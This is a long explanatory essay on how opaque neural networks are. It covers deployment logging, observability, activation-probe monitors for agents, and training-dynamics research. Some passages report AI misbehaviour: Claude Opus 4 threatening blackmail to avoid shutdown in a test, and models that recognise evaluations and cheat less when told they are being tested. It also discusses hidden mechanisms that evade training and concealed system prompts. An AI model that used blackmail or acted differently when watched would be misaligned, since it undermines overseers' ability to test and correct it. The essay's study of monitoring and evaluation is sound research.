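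Belrose also drew the stronger conclusion that gradient descent is "almost impossible to trick". If a model were secretly planning to kill its user, the plan would have to exist somewhere in the network's computations, and gradient descent takes all of them into account. Belrose argued that training would almost surely make the plan less likely, because training favours simple solutions and the plan would not earn the model better feedback.

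The kiosk network shows a gap in this reasoning. Its training step did not change the four parameters connected to neuron B, because that neuron was off. Gradient descent changes only parameters that affect the loss on the training examples, so a mechanism that stays inactive on all of those examples can survive unless something else, such as a penalty on large weights, removes it. Belrose's point about simplicity is a reason to think such a mechanism is less likely to arise, but it doesn't rule one out.

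Byrnes accepts that people can view all of a neural network's weights and run gradient descent on them, which nobody can do even with a mouse's brain. In return, he asks the other side to accept that a network's behaviour can be much harder to explain than that of other engineered systems. If a language model reliably answers "apple" to some prompt, finding a satisfying explanation of why it didn't answer "banana" might take decades of work. If an aircraft tends to pitch left in unusually low air pressure, its designers can probably find out why fairly quickly, and Linux programmers can often explain the operating system's odd behaviour within minutes. Byrnes proposes that everyone drop both "black box" and "white box" and state whichever fact they mean.

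Belrose didn't dispute this second fact. She replied that no complete description of a language model would be intuitive, because the model is too complex to hold in one's head, and that researchers can at best interpret selected parts. So a leading defender of the white-box label grants most of what critics mean by "black box". But her claim that people can analyse and manipulate networks "however we want at essentially no cost" remained in dispute.

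### A compiled program and an encrypted calculation

Byrnes tested this claim by asking what a software engineer would make of a one-terabyte compiled program. A compiler translates source code into instructions for the processor and usually discards the meaningful names and explanatory comments that programmers wrote. The engineer could read every bit of the program, pause it after any instruction and look up every value in memory. Decompilers can even turn the instructions back into something like source code. Byrnes predicted that most engineers would still call the program closer to a black box than a white one, and that few would expect to analyse it at essentially no cost.

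A network is in one way harder to understand than a compiled program. Somebody once understood the program's parts, and its source code may still exist, but nobody ever wrote readable source code for a network's weights. A network is more regular, though, because it repeats the same few operations in every layer, and this makes it easier to build tools that work on all of it.

The essay *Most People Don’t Realize We Have No Idea How Our AIs Work* makes a more extreme comparison, to homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer work on encrypted numbers without decrypting them. In a toy version, a client wants a server to add 20 and 30 without revealing either number to it. The client multiplies both by a secret key, 7, and sends 140 and 210. The server returns their sum, 350, which the client divides by 7 to get 50. Someone with a complete log of the server's calculation, but not the key,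 wouldn't know what the client added. This toy cipher is easy to break, but real ones are much harder to break.

The essay overstates how hard networks are to study when it says that a trained network is by default nearly as obscure to us as an encrypted calculation is to somebody without the key. Cryptographers design encryption so that a record of the calculation reveals nothing without the key, but training has no such purpose. Researchers have already recovered pieces of what networks compute, such as the step from Dallas to Texas to Austin. However, cryptographers have proved that, under standard assumptions, there are limits to what anyone can establish about a network by inspecting its weights.

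The essay grants that a network is not a black box to gradient descent, which can use every computation inside it. But it calls this a counterintuitive use of the term, because people who ask whether AI is a black box want to know what humans understand.

### Shaping a network without understanding it

Belrose answered the example of the compiled program by pointing out that a network is differentiable, so calculus can supply the slopes that training needs. Flipping one bit of a compiled program may do nothing or may crash it, so there is no slope to follow. Anyone who wants to change the program's behavior has to decompile and study it. Rice's theorem also rules out any general method for deciding interesting questions about what programs do.

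Someone who has a network's trillion weights, by contrast, can fine-tune it. Belrose suggested that if they worry the old behaviour survives fine-tuning, they can have the fine-tuned model generate training data and train a fresh network on it, though this takes a lot of computing power.

Byrnes replied that being easy to shape has almost nothing to do with being a white box. A sealed box with many knobs on the outside is easy to adjust but still a black box. An old thermostat with a broken dial can't be adjusted, but anyone can understand it after a 30-second explanation. Inside it, a strip of two metals bends as it warms and flips a switch at one fixed temperature.

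Pope has since said the argument was that optimisation that uses a system's internals controls the system better than optimisation that doesn't, even when the person in charge has no idea how the system works. By this account, it was never about understanding a network's mechanisms. This version is much easier to defend, but it does not support premise 4.

The kiosk's training step shows why the difference matters. The step improved the warm-day estimate, but it also changed the estimate for the cold day, which nobody was trying to change. Neuron A's activation on that day falls from 0.5 to 0.35, and the new calculation is:

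1.46 × 0.35 − 0.5 × 2.0 + 0.48 = −0.009

The network used to predict 25 sales on the cold day and now predicts about minus one. Because it has only nine parameters, the owner can trace the fault to neuron A, which is active on both days. The operator of a network with a billion parameters would probably discover the fault only by testing the cold day. Developers reduce such side effects by training on many examples at once, but they can't include everything that users will type.

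Developers learn some things about networks by shaping them, such as what kinds of data produce what kinds of behaviour. A commenter on *Most People Don’t Realize We Have No Idea How Our AIs Work* predicted, for instance, that every language model good at chess will turn out to have had a lot of chess in its training data. The commenter added that engineers can't redirect rocket exhaust after ignition but can redesign the rocket, and that people fly in planes without knowing every air current in detail.

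These are good reasons to think that people can use and improve networks without understanding their internals. Doboszewski and Elder make a similar case for science. People can trust an instrument because of its record, without knowing how it works, and the same can hold for an opaque algorithm. But in black hole imaging, Doboszewski and Elder would trust a learned method only where other methods provide independent checks on its results. An operator can check a model's code by running tests, but checking its personal advice is harder. Knowing that chess data produces chess ability also doesn't explain why a model chose a particular move or what it will do in an unusual position, which is the kind of explanation we should expect from premise 4.

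### Is "black box" an excuse?

Eryk Salvaggio's article for Tech Policy Press argues that talk of black boxes diverts attention from what companies do know. Developers choose the training data and the criteria for judging it, decide which safety measures to add, and write the system prompt, a set of instructions that the model receives before the user's message. Salvaggio calls these design decisions and wants companies to publish them. When outsiders don't know what rules a model follows, he writes, that is "just a policy decision" rather than a black box.

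One of Salvaggio's examples is Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI. Musk had promised an AI that would seek the truth about the universe. Salvaggio describes Grok as a standard language model made distinctive by an instruction in its system prompt to provide "truthful and based insights" and challenge mainstream narratives if necessary. A reader who knows about that instruction can explain much of Grok's character without examining its neurons.

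Salvaggio also discusses a test in which Anthropic had its model Claude Opus 4 act as an assistant at a fictional company. The model received emails showing that an engineer planned to shut it down and implying that he was having an affair. It produced blackmail threats in 84% of runs. Salvaggio finds this unsurprising, because the scenario left only blackmail or acceptance of the shutdown. The scenario explains why blackmail was likely, but not why the figure was 84% rather than 40%, or how the model would respond if the emails were slightly different.

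Knowing what goes into training doesn't let developers predict the result. *The Opacity of Descent* (2026) argues that researchers can't foresee what kind of solution gradient descent will find, and learn about its features only afterwards. The argument that "black box" is an excuse is therefore strongest when it concerns responsibility. A bank that trains a model on biased loan records is responsible for choosing those records, even if it can't explain the model's neurons.

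In Ratti's account of control in science, scientists have more control over a system when they are better able to check its results against their field's standards and trace how it reached them. Even when the learned representation is opaque, they can still keep meaningful control over other parts of a machine-learning project.

Access to the weights doesn't include access to these design decisions. Developers who release a model's weights often don't release the training data. An operator who downloads such a model can log every activation but can't look up which texts the developers trained it on.

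## What can be observed in a controlled deployment

In a controlled deployment, the operator can record everything the model does, so Premise 2 holds. The main obstacle is the size of the record. Control theory and brain research offer some evidence on whether such a record helps explain the model.

### What the operator can record

Suppose a bank sets up a controlled deployment, running an open model on its own machines as an assistant for its staff. For every answer, it can keep:

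- the version of the weights and of the software that runs them
- the full input, including the system prompt and any documents the software added
- every token of the output, with the probability the model gave it
- every activation
- every tool call, meaning a request from the model to an outside program such as a search engine, and the result

The activations take up by far the most space. GPT-OSS 20B, an open model OpenAI released in 2025, has 24 layers, and each layer passes on a list of 2,880 numbers per token. Each layer also contains 32 alternative MLP blocks with 2,880 neurons each, and uses four of them for each token.

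| Recorded for each token | Calculation | Numbers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Lists that the layers pass on | 24 × 2,880 | 69,120 |
| Neurons in the MLP blocks used | 24 × 4 × 2,880 | 276,480 |
| Total | | 345,600 |

At two bytes per number, that is about 0.7 megabytes per token, while the token's text takes about four bytes. A conversation of 1,000 tokens produces about 700 megabytes, and a million such conversations a day would produce about 700 terabytes. These figures leave out the numbers inside the attention parts and the final scores for about 200,000 possible tokens.

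Most operators don't need to store all this. If the weights stay fixed, the bank can save only the text and recompute the activations for any answer that later causes a problem, just as the kiosk's owner could redo an old estimate from a note of that day's weather.

Customers who use a model through an API (a service that receives text over the internet and sends text back) can log only their messages, the replies and sometimes the token probabilities. They can't see the activations or the provider's system prompt, and they have to trust the provider about which version of the model answered. Even Henry accepts that a language model is a black box to these customers.

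Limited access also constrains professional evaluators. METR (2026), a group that tests AI models for dangerous behaviour, wrote in its evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol that it might worry more if later models misbehaved much less, because they might have learned to evade detection. METR said an ordinary pre-release evaluation can't determine whether this has happened, because doing so requires deep access to internal systems.

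### Observability in control theory

Control engineers define a system as observable if its internal state can be worked out from its outputs over time.

The state of a train moving through a tunnel at constant speed consists of two variables, position and speed. If a sensor reports only the position, and readings one second apart are 10 metres and 13 metres, the speed must be 3 metres per second, so two readings are enough to determine both variables. If the sensor reports only the speed, every reading will be 3 metres per second, and no number of readings will determine where the train is in the tunnel.

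For larger systems, engineers use matrices. In this example, the state is x = (position, speed). Each second, the matrix A, with rows (1, 1) and (0, 1), turns x into the next state by adding the speed to the position. A row C represents the sensor, so the present reading is Cx and the next one is CAx. Stacking C on top of CA gives the observability matrix. With two variables and one sensor, the readings determine the state if and only if the determinant of this matrix isn't zero.

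| Sensor | C | CA | Determinant | Observable? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Position | (1, 0) | (1, 1) | 1 × 1 − 0 × 1 = 1 | Yes |
| Speed | (0, 1) | (0, 1) | 0 × 1 − 1 × 0 = 0 | No |

A fully logged network meets this standard trivially, because the log already contains the state and nothing has to be reconstructed. A train with one sensor for position and another for speed meets it in the same way.

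But the standard concerns only the values of the variables, not what they represent. The same matrix A also describes a savings account with a fixed daily deposit. Someone given the unlabeled readings 10 and 13 could work out that the second variable is 3 without knowing whether it was a speed or a deposit. The bank's log likewise contains 345,600 exact but unlabeled values per token.

Observability is more informative about the API customer. *Meanings and Feelings of Large Language Models* (Liu, Soatto and colleagues, 2024) treats a model with fixed weights as a system whose state is the text in its context window, the text it can take into account. Each new token enters the window and pushes out the oldest. If the window holds four tokens, a user who sees only the output knows the whole state after four tokens, while one who also knows the opening text knows it from the start.

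This no longer holds when the provider adds a system prompt the user can't see, because different states can then produce the same visible text. Suppose a shop's chatbot has a hidden instruction to recommend the shop's own batteries. A customer who asks only about opening hours may get the same reply with or without the instruction. Liu and colleagues call such hidden sequences of states "feelings", partly in jest, but they are seriously concerned that a provider could conceal malicious instructions this way. The bank can rule out hidden prompts because its own software assembles the full input.

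### A recorded microprocessor and a mapped worm

One way to test whether a complete record is enough for understanding is to study a machine that engineers already understand. *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (Jonas and Kording, 2017) applies this test to the MOS 6502, the processor in the Apple I and, in a nearly identical version, an Atari games console. An earlier team had removed the chip's casing, photographed the silicon and mapped all 3,510 transistors and their connections. A simulator based on the map gives the state of every transistor and the voltage on every wire, about 1.5 gigabytes of data per second.

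Jonas and Kording had the simulated chip start up three games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, and analysed the data with standard methods from brain research. They knew what a good answer would look like, because engineering students learn how a processor works. The processor reads an instruction from memory, decodes it and has modules such as adders and registers (small stores for numbers) carry it out.

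| Method | Result | What engineers know |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Disable one transistor at a time | 1,560 transistors were necessary for all three games and 1,565 for none; some of the others were necessary for only one game | Transistors do simple jobs such as addition, and none is specialised for a game |
| Compare each transistor's activity with the brightness of the latest pixel | A few transistors tracked brightness closely | The ones examined have no direct role in setting brightness |
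| Average the activity in each region | Rhythms similar to those in brain recordings | The rhythms are by-products of the computation |
| Test whether one region's past activity helps predict another's | The registers affect the accumulator, which holds results, but in Pitfall no influence appeared in the other direction | The accumulator does affect the registers |
| Reduce all the activity to six patterns | Some patterns matched the chip's clock and its signal for reading and writing | Both signals are real but reveal little about how the chip processes information |

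The methods found real structure, but none of them recovered the cycle of reading, decoding and carrying out instructions. More data couldn't have helped much, since the simulator already supplied complete data.

Jonas and Kording suggest that disabling transistors would have been more informative if they had been able to make the chip repeat a single operation. A network's operator can choose inputs that isolate one task, and can also compute gradients. But unlike the chip's engineers, the operator has no design to check an explanation against.

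Henry compared a language model to the roundworm *C. elegans*, which has only 302 neurons. Biologists have had its wiring diagram since the 1980s, but the diagram shows only which neurons connect, not how each one turns its inputs into an output. Jonas and Kording note that researchers don't yet have the techniques to reconstruct this, so some of the dispute about the worm may come from missing data. A network's log includes this data, so the chip is a closer comparison to a network than the worm is, and stronger evidence.

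### Frozen weights and changing context

Ordinary use doesn't change a language model's weights, because the software runs forward passes without any training step. Two people who use the same version therefore use the same weights, and any difference in how the model responds to them must have another cause.

Many language models now work as agents, which carry out a task in repeated steps. *Beyond the Black Box* (Tatsat and Shater, 2026) describes the parts of an agent that surround the model. The agent's memory holds the conversation so far and information it can look up, and its tools fetch data or take actions such as placing a trade. Both can change while the model's weights stay the same.

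Suppose an employee tells the bank's assistant on Monday that she is moving to the Madrid office, and the software saves a note. When she asks about public holidays on Friday, the software adds the note to the context, and the assistant now lists Spanish holidays. The weights are the same on both days, so comparing them would not explain the change. The bank therefore has to log stored notes and tool results. To keep the version fixed, it has to keep the system prompt and tools unchanged as well as the weights.

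A neural network's weights can keep changing after it is deployed. Companies that place advertisements have long retrained some of their models continually on users' clicks, and an operator could run a training step on a language model after every conversation. Each log entry would then come from a slightly different network, so the operator could repeat an old calculation only with a saved copy of the weights used in it.

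Regulated industries manage such updates through change control, in which a company describes a change, tests it against criteria set beforehand and records who approved it. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which reviews medical devices before sale, can authorise a predetermined change control plan together with a device. The plan has three parts:

- a description of the changes the manufacturer intends to make
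- a protocol for collecting data, retraining, testing and releasing the new version
- an assessment of the benefits and risks

For example, the manufacturer of software that flags strokes on brain scans might plan to retrain it whenever hospitals buy a new type of scanner. The plan could require the new version to find at least 95% of the strokes in a fixed set of scans, without more false alarms than before. If the new version passes, the manufacturer can release it without a new application. These criteria concern performance, so the manufacturer can meet them without explaining the network's weights.

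### Reruns, new inputs and models that recognise tests

Saving only the text and recomputing the activations later works if the rerun repeats the original calculation exactly, but reruns often differ slightly. Computers round the result of each addition, so the order in which they add numbers can change the total. With three significant digits, (100 + 0.4) + 0.4 gives 100, because each sum rounds back down, but 100 + (0.4 + 0.4) gives 101. A graphics chip may add numbers in a different order depending on how many requests it is handling at once.

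The differences are tiny, but they can change which token the software picks when two are almost equally likely, and all the text after that token may then differ. An operator can force a fixed order, though this slows the model somewhat. Feeding the saved answer back through the model instead of generating a new one also helps.

Operators also learn little from old logs about new kinds of input. Before releasing GPT-5.4 Thinking, OpenAI took anonymised conversations that users had held with an earlier model, had the new model rewrite the last reply in each, and labelled the results automatically. This is more realistic than testing with invented questions, but OpenAI still called the estimates imperfect, partly because what users ask for changes over time.

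Tests are also less reliable if the model can tell it is being tested, an ability researchers call evaluation awareness. OpenAI reported more signs of it in GPT-6.2 Astra than in GPT-6 Astra. This increase doesn't show that the model recognises every test, so it is not enough to support Mowshowitz's (2026) conclusion, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, that future Astra models will always be aware of evaluations unless OpenAI changes course.

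A model's awareness that it is being tested matters most when it changes the model's behaviour. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 a task designed to tempt models into cheating, and it cheated in 34% of runs. Adding a line that said the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour reduced the rate to 7%. The same line reduced the previous version's rate only slightly, from 57% to 53% for Fable 5.1. An evaluator who saw only the 7% would have underestimated Fable 5.2's cheating by a factor of about five. The experiment used a single environment and took a couple of days, and peralice calls it very tentative.

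A model that reacts to signs of a test also undermines any error bound calculated from that test, even when the questions are realistic. OpenAI has published examples of a model reasoning about how to get the best grade. The company wants models to avoid harmful actions because they are aligned, but a good score can't confirm that this is the reason if the model chose its actions to get that score.

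In a controlled deployment, the operator can review a sample of real conversations, including any reasoning the model wrote out, but this text may leave out what drove the answer. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Anthropic's interpretability team has therefore made it a priority to develop monitoring that reads activations directly.

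### Monitoring activations at Barclays

Tatsat and Shater, who work at the bank Barclays, developed a monitor of this kind for agents. It estimates, before an agent acts, whether the next step needs a tool and how risky the tool call would be. For GPT-OSS 20B it works as follows:

1. Just before each step, the monitor reads the lists of numbers that six of the 24 layers pass on, and averages them over the last 32 tokens.
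2. A sparse autoencoder, a second network trained to rewrite activations as a few active features from a large dictionary, converts the averages into features.
3. A probe, here a logistic regression like the bank's formula for loan defaults, uses 200 of these features to estimate the probability that the step needs a tool.
4. Another probe, with 1,000 features, rates the risk of the next tool call as low, medium or high.

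An operator could then let the agent continue, send the step to a person for review or block it. The monitor needs 6 × 2,880 = 17,280 numbers per token, about 5% of the total calculated earlier.

Tatsat and Shater trained the probes on recorded agent tasks and tested them on other tasks from the same collection. The tool probe was right on 75.3% of 1,993 steps. About half the steps needed a tool, so always giving the more common answer would have scored 52%. The probe could be useful because GPT-OSS often failed to call a tool when it should have. In one replay this happened 343 times, and the probe flagged about 258 of those cases. It also flagged 23% of the steps that needed no tool, and these false alarms would take up reviewers' time.

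The risk probe's accuracy of 90.3% was only slightly better than the 88.8% that labelling every call low-risk would have achieved, because 876 of the 987 tool calls were low-risk. The probe did catch 49 of the 69 high-risk calls.

Tatsat and Shater then applied the tool probe to a different benchmark without retraining it. The probe was correct on 87.7% of steps for GPT-OSS and 77.7% for Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google. They take this as a sign that the probe carries over to new data, but always answering "tool needed" would have done as well on GPT-OSS and better on Gemma. The error rates they report for the two models imply that about 88% of the steps needed a tool.

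The features are supposed to let an auditor see what set off a warning. For the tool probe on GPT-OSS, the strongest features have labels such as "numbers and numerical data" and "legal and formal language". An auditor can guess why a question full of figures might need a lookup, but can't tell from the labels why the model would call a tool for one such question and not another. When Tatsat and Shater set the ten strongest features to zero, four of ten probe decisions changed. This doesn't show whether the features also control what the model does.

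A probe that used the raw activations instead of the features was more accurate on the original collection. Tatsat and Shater kept the features because auditors can inspect them. A bank that only wanted the most accurate warnings on familiar tasks would choose the raw probe, but its staff would have less information about what triggered a warning.

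## Tracking parameters while a network trains

The weights have stopped changing by the time the bank logs its assistant's activations. Premise 3 is about the earlier period, when training sets the weights. Someone who saves enough checkpoints can follow how the weights change, and in a few cases these records have helped researchers explain how a network came to do what it does. In most of those cases, though, the researchers had to work out what to look for by other means.

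### The update rule and a complete log

Gradient descent applies one rule at every step:

new w = old w − learning rate × gradient

Here w is the list of all parameters, and the learning rate is the step size. In the kiosk's first training step, the learning rate was 0.02 and the output's weight on neuron A went from 1.5 to 1.46. Suppose the owner trains on the same warm day again. Neuron A's activation is now 1.82, and the estimate is 3.137, which is 0.137 too high. The slope is 2 × 0.137 × 1.82 = 0.50, so the weight becomes 1.46 − 0.02 × 0.50 = 1.45. The weight moved by 0.04 in the first step but only 0.01 in the second, because the first step changed five parameters, including this one, and together those changes removed most of the error.

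A complete training log would contain the starting weights, every training example in order, the learning rate at each step, any running averages the training software keeps, and the weights after each step. Much of this is redundant. *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning* (Stein and Raidl, 2026) points out that researchers who have the algorithm, its settings, the training data and the code have a complete description of the learning process. They could recompute any missing step, apart from rounding differences, but they would have to run the training again.

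Storing a large model's parameters at every training step is impractical. Pythia is a set of language models that EleutherAI built for this kind of research. According to *Neural Scaling Universality* (2026), the eight models have between 70 million and 12 billion parameters, and each trained for 143,000 steps on batches of about two million tokens. At two bytes per parameter, one copy of the largest model takes 24 gigabytes, and saving one at every step would take about 3.4 million gigabytes. EleutherAI instead published 154 snapshots of each model, 20 of them from the first 10,000 steps. Later snapshots are about 1,000 steps, or two billion tokens, apart. The training texts are also available in the order they were used.

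Few projects publish this much. The Allen Institute for AI releases checkpoints of its OLMo models. But *Linguistic Features of Local Geometry in Language Models* (2026) notes that the earliest available checkpoint of Apertus, another open model, comes after 210 billion tokens. Pythia's entire training used 286 billion tokens. Companies that release open weights usually publish only finished versions, so a bank that downloads one can track its own fine-tuning but not the earlier training.

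### How far the weights move and how far the outputs move

Parameter distance measures how far the weights have moved. To calculate it, we square the change in each parameter, add up the squares and take the square root. For the kiosk's first step this gives 0.086. Function distance measures how far the outputs have moved, as an average over a chosen set of inputs:

function distance = (1/n) × Σ d(f_w(xᵢ), f_v(xᵢ))

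Here w and v are the two sets of parameters, and d measures how much two outputs differ. The first training step moved the kiosk's estimates by 0.36 on the warm day and 0.26 on the cold day, so the function distance over these two days is 0.31, or 31 ice creams. Swapping neurons A and B leaves every estimate unchanged, so the function distance is zero, but the parameter distance is 5.74, nearly 70 times that of the training step.

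A small change in a parameter can also change many decisions. Suppose the bank refuses a loan if its regression estimates a chance of default above 11%. An applicant with three other loans and no late payments has log odds of −3 + 0.3 × 3 = −2.1, or a 10.9% chance, and gets the loan. If retraining moves the coefficient from 0.3 to 0.304, the log odds become −2.088 and the chance rises just above 11.0%, so the bank refuses the loan. If 400 of 1,000 applicants fit this description, a change of 0.004 in one parameter reverses the bank's decision for 40% of applicants.

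The function distance in this example depends on which outputs we compare and which applicants we test. It is 40% for decisions but tiny for probabilities, and it is zero for both on a test set of applicants without other loans. For language models, researchers often use the Kullback–Leibler divergence, Σ p × log(p/q), where p and q are the probabilities that the two versions give each token. If the old version gives two tokens 0.5 each and the new one gives them 0.6 and 0.4, the divergence is only 0.02, but the tokens are no longer tied, so software that always picks the likelier token will now always pick the first.

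Raw weights can also change noticeably without anyone knowing what the change means for the outputs. *Basic facts about language models during training* plots the distribution of Pythia's attention weights over time. In every model size studied, it starts as a normal distribution and shifts fairly suddenly to a logistic distribution after about 20,000 steps. The plot shows when the shift happened, but not what, if anything, the models learned at that point.

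### Why a smooth loss curve can hide a new mechanism

Developers mostly follow training through the loss curve, which falls quickly at first and then slowly and smoothly. The curve shows an average over all kinds of text. Suppose a model learns 100 skills, each affecting a different 1% of tokens, and each skill cuts the loss on those tokens from 4 to 2 within a few steps. Each skill then lowers the average loss by only 0.02, so if the model learns them at different times, the curve looks smooth even though it learned each one abruptly.

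*Sudden Drops in the Loss* (2023) describes a training run of the language model BERT in which performance on phrases jumped while the overall loss declined gradually. *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training* (Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra, 2025) introduces a method called POLCA to find such jumps. It multiplies the slope of each example's loss in a given direction of parameter space by the distance training moved in that direction, with a correction for curvature. It then groups the examples whose loss fell at the same time along the same direction. In a small model that learned to add three-digit numbers, grouping examples by their ordinary loss curves separated the digit positions but missed the skill of carrying a digit, while POLCA identified both.

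The training loss can also miss a change when training replaces one mechanism with another that does equally well on the training examples. A pupil who has memorised the multiplication table, for example, gives the same answers to a test on it after learning to multiply. Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025), in *Crosscoding Through Time*, found signs of continued internal change in a one-billion-parameter OLMo model. Its accuracy at matching verbs to subjects mostly levelled off after 33 billion tokens, but its activations kept changing up to three trillion.

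### How a small network learned modular addition

*Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023) describes a clear case of one mechanism replacing another. The paper studies a one-layer transformer trained to add two numbers modulo 113, which means keeping only the remainder after dividing the sum by 113. For example, 100 + 50 gives 37. The network was trained on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. It soon got all of these right and nearly all the others wrong, so it seemed to have memorised the answers. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on the unseen pairs rose sharply to almost 100%. Researchers call this delayed jump grokking.

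Nanda and colleagues worked out the finished network's algorithm from its weights and activations. It runs as follows:

1. The network turns each number into an angle, as if marking it on a clock face, and represents the angle by its sine and cosine.
2. It combines these values, using the school formulas for the sine and cosine of a sum, to get the angle of a + b.
3. For each possible answer c, it computes the cosine of the angle for a + b − c. This is 1, its highest value, when c is correct.
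4. It does this for several clocks that run at different speeds and adds up the scores.

An ordinary 12-hour clock shows why the network needs several speeds. For 9 + 5, the correct answer, 2, scores 1, but the wrong answer 3 scores cos(330°) = 0.87, which is nearly as high. On a clock that runs five times as fast, 2 still scores 1, but 3 scores −0.87. Adding the scores from both clocks gives 2 for the correct answer and 0 for the wrong one, a much wider gap. The network used five speeds. Removing any of them greatly increased the loss, while removing everything else from the output scores reduced the loss by 70%.

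With the algorithm in hand, they defined two progress measures, meaning quantities that change gradually before the visible jump. Restricted loss is the loss when only the five speeds remain in the output scores, so it falls as the clock algorithm improves. Excluded loss is the loss on the training pairs when only the five speeds are missing, so it rises as the network relies less on memorised answers. The researchers computed both for the whole training run and found three phases:

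| Phase | Passes through the data | What the measures showed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Memorisation | 0 to 1,400 | Training loss and excluded loss fell, while restricted loss stayed high |
| Circuit formation | 1,400 to 9,400 | Excluded loss rose and restricted loss began to fall, while training and test loss stayed flat |
| Cleanup | 9,400 to 14,000 | Restricted loss kept falling and test loss suddenly dropped |

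The network had therefore built the clock algorithm well before its test accuracy jumped. The jump came when weight decay, a penalty that pulls all weights towards zero, removed the memorised answers, which needed larger weights than the algorithm did. Without weight decay or a similar penalty, the networks didn't grok this task at all.

This is a success for tracking, but the researchers needed the finished algorithm before they could define either measure. They couldn't predict when the jump would come, and the analysis took a lot of manual work on a tiny network. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, still describes grokking as the setting where progress measures have worked most completely, and notes that researchers usually derive such measures from the end of training and then apply them to earlier stages.

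According to the review, the explanation did later lead to two predictions that experiments confirmed. If a memorising circuit and a general one compete, and weight decay favours the more efficient of the two, then the result should depend on how much data there is to memorise. The predicted effects were "ungrokking", in which a network that had generalised goes back to memorising, and "semi-grokking", in which it generalises only in part.

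### Induction heads

In 2022 Catherine Olsson and colleagues at Anthropic tracked a mechanism in language models that completes repeated text. Suppose a text mentions Ana Kovač and later uses the name "Ana" again. A model with this mechanism predicts "Kovač", even if it never saw the name in training. Two attention heads, which are units of a transformer's attention part, do this together:

1. At the first "Kovač", a previous-token head records that the token before it was "Ana".
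2. At the second "Ana", an induction head in a later layer looks for a position with that record, finds "Kovač" and raises its probability.

This is a simple form of in-context learning, in which a model uses the text in its input without any change to its weights. Olsson's team found that induction heads form within a short period, roughly 1–2% of the way through training in large models, and that in-context learning improves at the same time.

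Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (*Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, 2025) found that a simple equation combining batch size and context size predicts when induction heads form, regardless of model size. Whether they form depends strongly on how often, and how reliably, pairs of tokens repeat in the training text. Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (*On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, 2025) proved that training a simplified transformer changes its parameters only within a 19-dimensional part of parameter space, and observed that only three of these dimensions account for the induction head. The time until the induction head appears grows with the square of the context length, so doubling the context length makes it take about four times as long.

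However, induction heads now seem to play a smaller role in the finished model than first thought. Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, switched off heads in 12 language models. Especially in larger models, the ability to pick up a task from a few examples depended mainly on function-vector heads, which compute a summary of the task. Many of these heads started as induction heads and changed during training. A researcher who stopped tracking once the induction heads had formed would have missed the more important mechanism.

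### Finding stages without knowing what to look for

The local learning coefficient (LLC) can reveal a change in a network before anyone has worked out what algorithm the network uses. It measures how tightly the loss constrains the parameters around a given point. The LLC comes from singular learning theory, a branch of statistics for models, including neural networks, in which different parameters can give the same function.

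If a model has one parameter, w, and its loss is w², the loss stays below 0.0001 only when w is within 0.01 of zero. If the loss is w⁴, w can be anywhere within 0.1 of zero. In general, the volume of nearby parameters whose loss is within ε of the lowest shrinks roughly as ε^λ, ignoring a logarithmic factor. The exponent λ is the local learning coefficient (LLC), which is 1/2 for w² and 1/4 for w⁴. A lower LLC means that there are more ways to change the parameters without raising the loss much.

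For regular statistical models, *Estimating the Local Learning Coefficient at Scale* (2024) gives the LLC as half the number of parameters, so the bank's three-coefficient regression has an LLC of 1.5. The kiosk network has nine parameters but only seven independent ways to vary its function, so its LLC is at most 3.5 instead of 4.5. In this sense, the LLC measures complexity without counting redundant parameters. Researchers estimate it for large networks by randomly sampling nearby weights, favoring those with low loss, and measuring how much the loss rises on average.

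Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, estimated the LLC throughout the training of a language model with about three million parameters. They divided training wherever the curve levelled off, then used other measurements to find out what had changed in each stage:

| Training steps | What changed |
| --- | --- |
| 0 to 900 | The model learned which token tends to follow the current one |
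| 900 to 6,500 | It learned common sequences of three or four tokens |
| 6,500 to 8,500 | Previous-token heads formed |
| 8,500 to 17,000 | Induction heads formed, and in-context learning improved |

In the second stage, the heads that would later form the induction mechanism had begun to pass information to each other, before this was visible in the outputs or the attention patterns. Hoogland and colleagues found no significant change in a fifth stage. They saw similar stages when they repeated the training from different random starting weights.

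They also trained a small transformer to fit straight-line relationships from examples in its input. Late in training, it kept improving on typical inputs while getting worse on unusually large ones. The LLC fell over this period, and many weights in one part of the network went to zero. The average loss on typical inputs would have shown only the improvement.

Researchers can use the LLC to find when in training to look for a change, but it doesn't identify what changed. Hoogland and colleagues expect it to detect only large changes, and they haven't shown that changes in the LLC cause changes in the network. Strictly, the theory defines the LLC only at points of lowest loss, and a network in the middle of training isn't at one. *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient* (2024) adapts the measure to track individual attention heads.

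### Following features through larger models

More recent work follows features in models up to a few thousand times larger. The main tool is the crosscoder, a sparse autoencoder fitted to several checkpoints at once so that researchers can track the same feature across them. *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training* (Ge, Shu and colleagues, 2025) applied crosscoders to a middle layer of two Pythia models, with 160 million and 6.9 billion parameters, at 32 of the 154 checkpoints. The crosscoder shrinks a feature's contribution almost to zero at checkpoints where the feature is absent, which shows when each feature appeared and how long it lasted.

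Most features began to form around step 1,000. Before that, the models mainly learned how common each token is and which tokens tend to follow which. In the larger model, features that respond to the previous token appeared between about steps 1,000 and 5,000, and induction features mostly between 10,000 and 100,000. Olsson's team reported that induction heads form much earlier, at 1–2% of training, which would be about steps 1,400 to 2,900 in Pythia. The two findings needn't conflict, because a head can exist long before the model has built all the features that depend on it.

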